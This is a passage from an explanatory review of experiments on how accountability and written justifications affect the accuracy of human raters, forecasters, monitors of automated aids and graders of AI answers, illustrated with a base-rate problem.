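The calculation assumes that all mistakes are equally easy to defend, which may not be true. A grader who has wrongly accepted a polished answer can quote its definitions and steps, while one who has wrongly accepted a plain answer has much less to quote and may stop defending it sooner. Wrongly rejecting a plain answer is easier to defend than wrongly rejecting a polished one, because a grader who has rejected Answer B can always point to the explanation it lacks. If mistakes do differ in this way, defending verdicts would favor polished answers somewhat even when first impressions didn't.

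## Raters and monitors who made fewer errors when accountable

Accountability can also keep people from settling on a wrong verdict. In *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983), Tetlock had participants read the evidence in a murder trial and judge the defendant's guilt. Some read the prosecution's evidence first, and others the defense's. Participants who did not expect to justify their judgment leaned toward the side they had read first, a bias called the primacy effect.

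Participants who learned before reading that they would have to justify their judgment showed no primacy effect and remembered the evidence better. Those who learned it only after reading were still swayed by the order of the evidence. According to Tetlock's 1985 essay, accountability helped only when people knew about it in advance.

These participants had not yet given a verdict when they received late notice, so they had nothing to defend. The notice more likely failed because early evidence affects how people interpret the rest. Someone who already thinks the defendant is guilty may read an alibi as an excuse, and learning afterwards that they are accountable can't change how they read it. A grader who reads Answer A first and finds it convincing may assume Answer B's "about 9%" is a mistake. But unlike a juror listening to testimony, the grader can reread both answers, so the delay might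 matter less in grading if they do.

### Predicting a stranger's answers

*Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (Tetlock and Kim, 1987) tested the same three arrangements (no accountability, early notice and late notice) on a task with an answer key. Participants saw how real people had answered 16 items on a personality test, then predicted those people's answers to 16 other items.

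Participants with early notice formed more complex impressions and made more accurate predictions than either of the other groups. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better. Participants with late notice again showed no such improvement.

Participants in this experiment had more useful information than those who predicted Robert's GPA. A person's answers to half of a personality test help to predict the other half, so someone who considers more of them should do better. Robert's hobbies didn't help to predict his GPA, however carefully people considered them.

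Useful information doesn't guarantee an improvement. Ruscio (2000) had 112 people make clinical predictions and found that accountability improved their confidence judgments under some conditions but was unrelated to their accuracy. A grader would show the same limited improvement by becoming less sure that Answer A is right but still accepting it.

### Monitors of an automated aid

Monitoring a machine that gives advice is more like grading AI answers than judging a defendant is, because the monitor has to notice when the machine is wrong. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a simplified flight task that she and her colleagues used to study this kind of monitoring. Students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also watched a map and a set of gauges, and pressed the correct button when something happened on either. An automated aid announced most of these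 events and recommended a response. The researchers told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map never were.

The aid made two kinds of error possible. In an omission error, the student misses an event because the aid didn't announce it. In a commission error, the student follows a recommendation that the gauges or the map contradict. Commission errors are the closest equivalent to false acceptance.

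Both kinds of error were common without any special accountability. In an experiment with 80 students, those who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 events it failed to announce, while those without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same events. The aid also gave six wrong recommendations, and students who had it followed an average of 3.92 of them. Overrating the aid does not explain this, since they guessed on average that about 82% of its recommendations were right, when the true figure was 94%.

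Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then added accountability to this kind of task in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), and varied what the students were accountable for. Students accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not accountable. Accountability for keeping the symbol on target, or for responding quickly, did not reduce these errors.

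The students' divided attention may explain these results. Checking a gauge takes time and distracts from the joystick, so students who are accountable for speed or tracking have a reason to trust the aid and move on. Graders who are accountable for how many answers they grade per hour have the same reason to trust a tidy layout instead of checking the answer.

Telling people to be careful was less effective. In another experiment in Skitka's report, 144 students did the flight task alone or in pairs. Some were told they could check the aid's recommendations, and others were told they must. A third group was told to check and was also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" with every recommendation.

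| Training | Average commission errors out of 6 |
| --- | --- |
| "You can verify" | 3.84 |
| "You must verify" | 3.31 |
| Explanation of both errors, plus "you must verify" | 2.59 |

The explanation made a statistically significant difference, but the instruction to verify, the on-screen prompt and the second crew member did not. A company might therefore gain little from adding "please check carefully" to a grading form or from having two graders work side by side. Showing graders examples of polished but wrong answers seems more promising, though students who had heard about the errors still followed more than two in five of the wrong recommendations.

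The flight task is easier than grading in one important respect. The students always had an accurate gauge on the screen, and a glance at it would show that the aid was wrong. A grader has no such gauge for Answer A and has to work out the 9% themselves.

### Pilots, worse aids and AI partners

The benefit was less clear among professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which they could make omission and commission errors. Telling pilots they were accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

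This second result is only a correlation, from an analysis the researchers ran afterwards. Careful pilots may both check their instruments more and feel more accountable, without either causing the other. The null result resembles those from auditors. Both groups may be so used to being reviewed that an experimenter's instructions don't matter.

In Shah and Bliss (2017), *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with help from a decision aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among accountable students. We would hope for the same pattern in grading, where accountability should matter most when the model is often wrong. The study had only about 13 students in each condition,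 so the result needs to be replicated.

In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only two published experiments on accountability in people working with automation, one by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick and one by Shah and Bliss. He also pointed out that a researcher had been present as an authority figure in earlier work, whereas most people use automation without one present. Online graders may likewise never meet the person who reviews them.

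Wilkins had 40 people play a simulation with a computer-controlled partner and no authority figure. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) appears to describe the same experiment. Those who expected an interview shared more resources with the partner. The players' own scores and the partner's scores also differed significantly between the groups, but the combined score did not. Accountability can therefore change how people treat an AI system without making the pair perform better.

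Researchers also need to check whether accountable people reject good advice. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people usually rely more on advisers they know to be accurate, but that it is unclear whether this is equally true of algorithms when accountability is high. A manager who has to defend a figure in a financial report might prefer a less accurate human estimate because it is easier to explain. Similarly, a grader might reject a correct answer because "the model said so" sounds like a poor reason for accepting it.

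### Correcting labels attributed to an AI

A more recent experiment closely resembles grading, although it tested effort and money instead of accountability. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and the participant had to decide whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong and why.

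Beck and colleagues scored the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure. People caught some types of error much more often than others.

| Error in the suggested figure | Share of the time people caught it |
| --- | --- |
| Mistyped number | 82% |
| Correct number taken from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Number that breaks the rules about what to count | 31% |

Anyone who compares the digits can catch a mistyped number, but catching one that breaks the rules requires understanding the rules, for example that a figure must cover the whole company. Another table had a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know about two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of people judged it correctly.

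Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, but the bonus did not improve accuracy. Beck and colleagues suggest that people were already doing their best, or that the bonus was too small. If everyone had the same chance of winning, the bonus was worth 7.5p on average, so this is weak evidence against incentives in general. But if people were already trying hard, more pressure would not have helped them with the rules they didn't understand.

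The researchers also made half of the participants enter the right number whenever they rejected a figure, which made rejecting more work than accepting. These participants accepted more of the wrong figures but also rejected fewer of the right ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). The difference in accuracy was no longer significant in a regression that adjusted for other factors. A company that looked only at accuracy could therefore miss an increase in false acceptances.

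Many review systems have the same imbalance. If a grader has to explain a rejection but not an acceptance, accepting Answer A is quicker. A fairer form would require the same work for either verdict, such as having the grader first estimate the probability that the answer is correct.

Attitudes toward AI mattered more than the bonus. Among the participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those with a less favorable view of AI and automation were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers measured these attitudes but did not change them, so making graders skeptical might not have the same effect as hiring skeptics.

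### Performance ratings: accuracy and leniency

Mero and Motowidlo (1995), in *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance*, had 247 undergraduates play a manager in two sessions over two weeks. The students watched videotaped scenes of four subordinates doing good and bad work. The researchers set each subordinate's true score by varying the proportion of good and bad scenes, so they could measure how accurate the ratings were.

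Students who had to justify their ratings in writing to the experimenter rated the subordinates more accurately. The videos contained the evidence they needed, so remembering and weighing more of the scenes would bring a rating closer to the true score.

The results for leniency are less encouraging. Among students told that the subordinates' previous ratings had been too low, those who were accountable gave higher ratings than those who were not. Having to justify a rating therefore also made students more responsive to a hint about what the ratings should be. A manager who tells graders "we've been too harsh on the model lately" could get a similar response even if the graders had not been harsh.

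A thesis on interviews, *The social context of accountability*, found the same sensitivity in the other direction, this time with a clear loss of accuracy. Its 191 participants rated an interviewer's performance. Some expected feedback on their justifications, and some expected a reward for ratings close to the true scores. Half of all participants also learned that a supervisor had rated the interviewer badly. Accountable participants who knew the supervisor's opinion gave lower ratings, and the overall level of their ratings was further from the true level.

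Contrary to expectation and to Mero and Motowidlo's result, accountable participants who did not know the supervisor's opinion did not become more accurate at telling good aspects of the performance from bad ones. Encouragingly, participants who expected both feedback and a reward for accuracy did not process the information less thoroughly after hearing the supervisor's opinion. The thesis had not predicted this, so it is more a reason to run another experiment than a finding to rely on.

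Student ratings of actors are also a limited guide to what real supervisors do. Companies often use accountability to reduce discrimination, but no field experiment had tested this in workplaces until *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (2026), published in July in *Psychological Science*. The researchers preregistered their analyses, so they could not choose the most favorable comparison afterwards.

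Ratings can show no racial gap and still be inaccurate. If supervisors give everyone the top score, there is no gap, but the ratings no longer distinguish good work from bad. In grading, the equivalent gap would be the difference in acceptance rates between polished and plain answers of equal quality. A grader could close it by accepting everything, including Answer A. Tests of whether accountability improves fairness in either setting should therefore also compare the ratings with an independent measure of the work.

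### Ten months of forecasting

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two, which leaves little time to learn from mistakes. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) followed 1,850 people through a ten-month forecasting tournament. Participants estimated the probability of up to 137 events, such as North Korea testing a long-range missile by a certain date, and could update their estimates at any time.

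The researchers randomly assigned each of these people to one of three kinds of accountability. All received the same 90 minutes of training, which included advice such as looking up how often similar events had happened.

- Forecasters accountable for outcomes learned that only their accuracy counted.
- Forecasters accountable for process received monthly scores for how they worked. Half of the score came from measures of activity such as how often they updated their forecasts and how many links they cited, and the other half from other forecasters' ratings of their written explanations.
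- Under hybrid accountability, accuracy and process counted equally.

Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. If someone gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, the score is

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125.

The researchers averaged the forecasts within each condition and scored the averages. The last column of the table converts each score into the probability a forecaster would have to assign to the correct side of every yes-or-no question to get that score.

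| Accountability | Brier score | Equivalent chance given to the correct side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | 0.277 | 63% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 61% |
| Process | 0.330 | 59% |

Forecasters held accountable for outcomes were the most accurate, and those held accountable for process were significantly less accurate than both the outcome and hybrid groups. Among individual forecasters, the hybrid and outcome groups did about equally well. Individuals in the process and outcome groups also started out about equally accurate, but those in the outcome group did better on questions later in the season.

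Laboratory research on process accountability would suggest the opposite result, and time probably explains part of the difference. Over ten months, forecasters accountable for outcomes could learn which habits worked and keep them, which people can't do in a single session. Forecasters in the process group also learned how the events turned out, but they were scored on other things.

In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the training's guidelines more often were more accurate, so the training itself was not at fault. The process group had the strongest incentive to report using the guidelines, yet it still came last. A grading rubric could have the same problem. Good graders may check definitions and steps more often than bad ones, but rewarding every grader for these checks can produce the checks without the judgment that good graders bring to them.

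Chang and colleagues also report that accountability of any kind beat none, but the evidence for this is weaker. On a separate platform, the average forecasts of people accountable for outcomes scored 0.282, compared with 0.411 for people who were not accountable. This is a large gap, equivalent to putting 62% rather than 55% probability on the correct outcome. However, the article is inconsistent about whether the researchers assigned people to these two conditions at random. The unaccountable forecasters also received no training or feedback. Training made almost no difference elsewhere in the tournament, but feedback could account for much of the gap, since it is hard to improve without learning which forecasts were wrong.

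One advantage of process accountability was that forecasters who had to answer for their reasoning became more persuasive, though not more often right. Other forecasters changed their own forecast 10.6% of the time after reading an explanation from the process group, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group. When they did, their accuracy improved by about the same amount whichever group the explanation came from.

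This was useful in the tournament because 85% of such changes made the reader's forecast more accurate. But the same skill could do harm on a question with a tempting wrong answer, because a grader who has learned to write convincing explanations and believes the 90% will be better at persuading colleagues of it.

### Errors that more effort can find

Accountability helped most in these experiments when more effort could uncover the mistake, as Lerner and Tetlock's account predicts. The students in the flight task could check a gauge, and the raters of the four subordinates could think back to more of the scenes. But the people who didn't understand the emissions rules could not have applied them however hard they tried.

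As a rough illustration, suppose graders look for the error in Answer A 40% of the time without accountability and 80% of the time with it. They reject the answer if they look for the error and can recognize it, and otherwise accept it.

| Graders able to recognize the error | False acceptances without accountability | False acceptances with accountability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 64% | 28% |
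| 30% | 88% | 76% |

The figures are invented except for the 30%, which is close to the share of people who caught the rule-based errors in the emissions tables. If only 30% of graders can recognize the error, doubling their effort prevents only 12 false acceptances in 100. If teaching graders to count people out of 1,000 raised that share to 90%, false acceptances would fall to 64% even if the graders looked no harder.

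The effect of accountability also depends on what the audience wants. Chang and colleagues imagine forecasters who answer to people who reward funny explanations. These forecasters would presumably become funnier. In the flight task, students became more accurate when they were accountable for accuracy or overall performance, but not when they were accountable for speed. The staff in *Do the Right Thing* answered to supervisors who preferred a particular style of thinking, and the raters who heard that earlier ratings were too low had in effect been told to rate higher.

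Tetlock gave the journalist Beck a more demanding list of conditions under which accountability reduces errors. People have to respect the audience, not know its views, and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. The forecasting tournament suggests an exception to the second condition. Forecasters accountable for outcomes knew what their evaluators wanted, but this did them no harm because the evaluators wanted accuracy and had no opinion about what the forecasts should be.

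Accuracy was easy to check in these experiments because the outcomes of the forecasting questions eventually became known and the flight simulator recorded every wrong button press. A company can do something similar by mixing questions with known answers into a grader's work and telling the grader soon afterwards which verdicts were wrong. Some of these questions should have tempting wrong answers, because a grader can score well on easy questions and still accept a wrong answer that looks right.

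Neither condition guarantees an improvement. The pilots had instruments to check and strong reasons to care about accuracy, yet telling them that they were accountable changed little. Rather than explain such results only after the fact, researchers could test whether accountability reduces only the errors that more effort would catch. They could first give one group of graders unlimited time and a generous payment for each error found, to identify the errors that effort can catch. A second group would then grade the same answers at normal speed, with half of them accountable for accuracy. The explanation holds up if accountability reduces false acceptances only for the errors that the first group found. If it also helps with the other errors, or helps with neither kind, a different explanation is needed.

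## Annotators who must write down their reasons

A company can try to make graders accountable for accuracy by requiring a written reason for every verdict. This rule makes graders put their reasons into words and leads them to expect that someone will judge those reasons. Either effect alone could change a verdict.

Tetlock and Boettger's experiment with Robert and David isolated the effect of the audience. Every participant wrote down thoughts before making a prediction, but only half expected an interview, so writing alone can't explain why the accountable participants diluted their predictions more. Other experiments have examined the effect of the writing itself.

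### Reasons for liking a jam

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 college students taste and rate brands of strawberry jam. Before rating the jams, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, and the other half wrote down why they had chosen their major. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the ratings correlated with those of trained experts at 0.55 among students who had written about their majors, but at only 0.11 among those who had written about the jams.

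In a second study, 243 students considered which college courses they preferred. Students who analyzed their reasons and students who evaluated every attribute of every course both made choices that agreed less with expert opinion. Wilson and Schooler suggest that evaluating many attributes made students' judgments more moderate, so they distinguished less between the courses. This resembles the dilution effect, and a grading rubric with a dozen categories might make graders distinguish less between answers.

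Their explanation is that analyzing reasons draws attention to the wrong criteria. People often can't say exactly why they like something, so they write down what is easy to express and sounds plausible, such as a jam's chunkiness, and then change their opinion to match. The students' ratings did closely match the reasons they had written.

But as The MIT Press Reader points out, students may also have made their ratings match their reasons because they wanted to look consistent. Most of them also tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they may have partly forgotten the earlier ones. In an early version of the experiment, five students gave their reasons immediately after tasting each jam, and their ratings agreed more closely with the experts', but five students are too few to settle the matter. Someone who disagrees with an expert about jam also isn't necessarily wrong.

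*Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) avoided some of these problems by letting people take home what they chose. In the study, 43 female students saw five posters. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, including a photograph of a cat on a rope. About half of the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, after learning that they would not have to hand in their answers. The experimenter threw them in the trash. All the students then rated the posters anonymously and chose one while nobody was watching.

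Twenty of the 21 students who hadn't analyzed their reasons (95%) chose one of the paintings, compared with 14 of the 22 who had (64%). When a different experimenter called about three weeks later, the students who had analyzed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters. The groups were small, but these students had almost no audience to please, so analyzing reasons can probably change a judgment by itself.

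Popular accounts sometimes confuse the effect of giving reasons with the effect of having an audience. A teaching video by Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel illustrates the jam study with someone who thinks too much about where to eat, partly because a friend wants an explanation. That friend is an audience, which the poster experiment was designed to exclude.

Wilson and colleagues argue that people focus on features that are "easy to verbalize." Someone who likes a Monet may find it easiest to say that a haystack is a boring subject, and then start to like the painting less. A grader could make a similar mistake with Answer A, whose definitions and numbered steps are easy to describe. A vague suspicion that tests for rare diseases produce many false alarms points toward the right answer but is harder to put into words. A grader who has to give reasons might write about the steps and talk themselves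 out of the suspicion. Asking for reasons before the verdict wouldn't prevent this, because the students in these experiments also wrote their reasons first.

### What people can put into words

Putting thoughts into words makes judgment worse in some cases but not others. *Thoughts Beyond Words* (Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks, 1993) describes earlier research in which people who tried to describe a face were later worse at recognizing it, while describing a spoken statement slightly improved their memory of it. A description can capture most of a sentence but leaves out much of what makes a face recognizable.

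In their own experiments, Schooler and colleagues used insight problems, in which people typically get stuck until the solution suddenly occurs to them. In one example, a man dies in a car accident, and the doctor who sees his injured son says, "This child is my son!" The solution is that the doctor is the boy's mother. Thinking aloud made people worse at solving insight problems but had no effect on other problems.

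The disease test is probably closer to the second kind. People rarely get stuck on it, because 90% comes to mind too easily. They can also describe each step of the correct calculation, so explaining that "10 people are ill, and the test catches 9 of them" shouldn't interfere with the counting. Realizing that Answer A addresses the wrong question may take something more like insight, but none of these experiments tested that.

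Knowledge may also protect people. Wilson and colleagues describe a 1989 study in which people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analyzing their reasons, while knowledgeable people did not. The knowledgeable people thought of reasons that fit their existing views. A grader who understands base rates can therefore probably explain a verdict safely, but the risk is greater for one who has only a hunch.

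### Copying out the evidence

Requiring a more specific kind of reason has produced much better results. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) paid online workers 5 cents per judgment to decide whether a web page was relevant to a search topic. Some workers gave only a verdict, while others also had to copy two or three supporting sentences from the page. If the text didn't help, for example because the page was mostly pictures, they typed a set phrase instead, as happened about 10% of the time.

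The researchers used 700 pages that expert judges had already assessed. For each version of the task, they collected five workers' verdicts on each page.

| Measure | Verdict only | Verdict and copied text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of one worker | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five workers' combined verdict | 86% | 92% |
| Agreement between workers | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Average time for experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

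The agreement score is 0 when workers agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. Here agreement and accuracy rose together.

The experts considered 54% of the pages relevant, so a worker who marked every page relevant without reading it would have scored 54%. Individual workers who gave only a verdict beat that score by 11 points, while those who copied text beat it by 26, more than twice as much. The combined verdicts of three workers who copied text were also more accurate than those of five who didn't.

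The small difference in time applies only to workers who completed at least 20 tasks. They were 8% of the workers but produced about half of the judgments. Even these workers took longer to reach their full speed when they had to copy text. In an earlier study of movie reviews, highlighting the evidence roughly doubled the time trusted annotators needed. If a company's graders leave after a few days, asking them for written evidence will probably add more than a little time.

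### Did the evidence help, or the prospect of a check?

McDonnell and colleagues ignored the copied text when they calculated these accuracy figures, so the improvement came from asking workers to provide it. Workers who had to find a supporting passage may have read the page more carefully. Guessing also no longer saved much time, because finding a passage that fits a random verdict takes about as much effort as judging the page honestly.

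Accountability may have contributed too. The researchers expected workers to be less tempted to cheat if they thought someone could check the copied text, and the workers presumably didn't know that nobody would use it. So the experiment doesn't separate the effect of finding evidence from the effect of expecting a check. To do that, the researchers would have had to tell some workers that a computer would delete the text immediately.

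The workers may also have differed between the two versions. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) note in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* that both versions paid the same, so people who expected copying to be slow may have avoided or abandoned that version. They checked whether experience explained the result, using the 43% of the data that remained after a data loss. Workers who copied text were more accurate in both the inexperienced group (74.7%, compared with 61.5%) and the experienced group (78.5%, compared with 63%). This makes experience an unlikely explanation, but more conscientious workers could still have been more willing to copy text.

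The evidence that free-form reasons improve accuracy is weaker. Kutlu and colleagues describe a 2017 image-labeling study (by a different Chang from the one who led the forecasting study) in which asking people to justify their labels in their own words did not, by itself, increase accuracy. In a 2016 study by Drapeau and colleagues, workers justified their answers, then read an argument for the opposite answer and could change their minds. This generally improved accuracy, but spending the same money on simple labels from more people would have produced better results. The gain may have come from reading the opposing argument rather than from writing the justification.

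These studies used different tasks, so they don't prove that copied evidence works better than free-form reasons. The practical advantage of copied evidence is clearer, because a computer can check whether a copied sentence appears on the page but can't easily tell whether a reason like "good source of information" reflects any reading. When another researcher required open-ended feedback on tasks of this kind, many workers submitted unhelpful text.

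### Evidence that contradicts the verdict

Copied text can also reveal a mistake that the worker missed. One worker judged a page "Definitely Not Relevant" to someone looking for a dog to adopt, but supported this with a passage that began, "The dogs listed here all require a new home." A second worker saw the contradiction and changed the verdict. If the first worker had written "not what the user needs," the second would have had to read the whole page to find the mistake.

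This example comes from a third version of the task, in which reviewers saw the page, the first worker's verdict and the copied text. Reviewers corrected 82% of the first workers' errors and introduced no new ones. These figures probably describe four reviewers' combined verdicts, since they imply an accuracy of 96%, which McDonnell and colleagues report for one worker and four reviewers. With only one reviewer, accuracy was 85%, but the reviewers still did more than approve whatever verdict they saw.

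Written evidence would also have helped identify any mistakes in the answer key. In a pilot study with a different set of expert judgments, the workers agreed with each other and with one of the researchers, but not with the experts. The researchers never found out why, because the experts hadn't recorded their reasons. A company that checks graders against an answer key could have the same problem if whoever wrote the key believed the 90% figure.

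### Three reasons for accepting Answer A

Asking graders to copy supporting text would work less well for Answer A than it did for web pages. One useful passage is enough to show that a page is relevant, but as Kutlu and colleagues point out, a useless passage doesn't show that the page is irrelevant, because the useful part may be elsewhere. With an AI answer, a grader can show that the answer is wrong by copying one false statement, but copying a true statement can't show that the conclusion is right.

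The table lists three justifications a grader might write when required to explain why they accepted Answer A. A simple test of each is whether it would support the verdict just as well if the last line of Answer A had 9% instead of 90%.

| Written reason | Equally good support for an answer of 9%? | Exposes the error? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Clear, complete, well structured" | Yes | No |
| "It states correctly that the test detects 90% of cases" | Yes | No |
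| "Of 1,000 people, about 89 healthy people and 9 ill people test positive" | No, it supports 9% much better | Yes |

The first reason is free-form. Only a reviewer who has already found the error, that Answer A never uses the false alarm rate, could object that the answer is incomplete. Other reviewers can only agree that it looks complete.

The second reason meets the standard that McDonnell and colleagues set, because it points to something in Answer A that a reviewer can find and confirm. But the reviewer confirms only the detection rate, which was never in doubt. This may be even more dangerous than the first reason, because a successful check makes the verdict look better supported than it is.

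Only the third reason includes evidence that could contradict the conclusion. If 89 healthy people and 9 ill people test positive, most people with a positive result are healthy, so 90% can't be right. The grader may notice this while writing down the numbers. If not, the reviewer can catch it from the note alone, as the second worker did with the dogs.

The count doesn't have to be exact. A grader who takes 9% of all 1,000 people, instead of 9% of the 990 healthy ones, gets 90 false positives. That makes 9 ill people out of 99 positive results, which is still about 9%.

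Requiring a reason therefore helps when the reason depends on evidence that could have gone against the verdict. Copying text from web pages met this condition because a worker looking for a passage about adopting dogs might not find one. But a grader looking for a good sentence in Answer A will find one even if Answer B is better.

It is hard to know which evidence to ask for. A form that asks for the number of false positives per 1,000 people reveals half of the solution, and its designer must already understand the problem. A company could use a more general instruction, such as "Work out the answer yourself, write down the numbers, and say whether they agree with the conclusion." A grader who doesn't understand base rates might then write "90% detection rate, so 90%." This would not correct the grader, but unlike a comment such as "well structured," it would show a competent reviewer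 exactly what went wrong.

Comparing graders' reasons with one another is a less reliable check. McDonnell and colleagues raised the accuracy of five workers' combined verdict from 92% to 96% by discarding verdicts when the copied text had little in common with what other workers had copied. But *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018), a later study that collected about 25,000 judgments, found that the same kind of filter reduced accuracy. Graders who fall for the 90% trap would probably all copy the sentence about the detection rate. If they were the majority, the filter would keep their verdicts and might discard the verdict of the one grader who wrote down the number of false positives.

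Dietz considers criteria written with the nugget tool accountable because anyone can trace each one to something an expert did. Psychological accountability is different, because an expert can leave a complete record without expecting anyone to ask about it. A traceable record also helps only if it contains something worth checking.

### No direct test with AI answers

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have required graders of AI answers to justify their verdicts, or varied whether they expected a review, and then measured how often they accepted wrong answers. Beck and colleagues came close by measuring how often people accepted wrong figures attributed to an AI, but they did not ask for reasons. Zhang and colleagues found errors in AI summaries that people had accepted, but they relied on existing verdicts. McDonnell and colleagues varied whether workers had to provide evidence,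 but the workers judged web pages, and the paper reports overall accuracy, not how often workers accepted an irrelevant page.

The missing experiment would need six groups. Graders would give no reason, a free-form reason, or a calculation of their own. In each condition, the researchers would tell half the graders that a reviewer would question them, and the other half that nobody would see what they wrote. Everyone would grade the same mix of right and wrong answers, including some polished but wrong ones, and the researchers would report false acceptances and false rejections separately.

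Such an experiment is feasible. If each person graded one wrong answer, each group would need about 385 people to give the conventional 80% chance of detecting a drop in false acceptances from 60% to 50% between two groups. Six groups would need about 2,300 people, fewer than the 2,784 Beck and colleagues recruited. Testing whether the reviewer changes the effect of writing reasons would take considerably more people.

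If free-form reasons increased false acceptances even when nobody would read them, the cause would be the writing, as in the poster experiment. If they did so only when graders expected a reviewer, the cause would more likely be that graders were looking for something easy to defend. If calculations reduced false acceptances equally with and without a reviewer, a company could get the benefit by changing the form, without making graders worry about who would read it.
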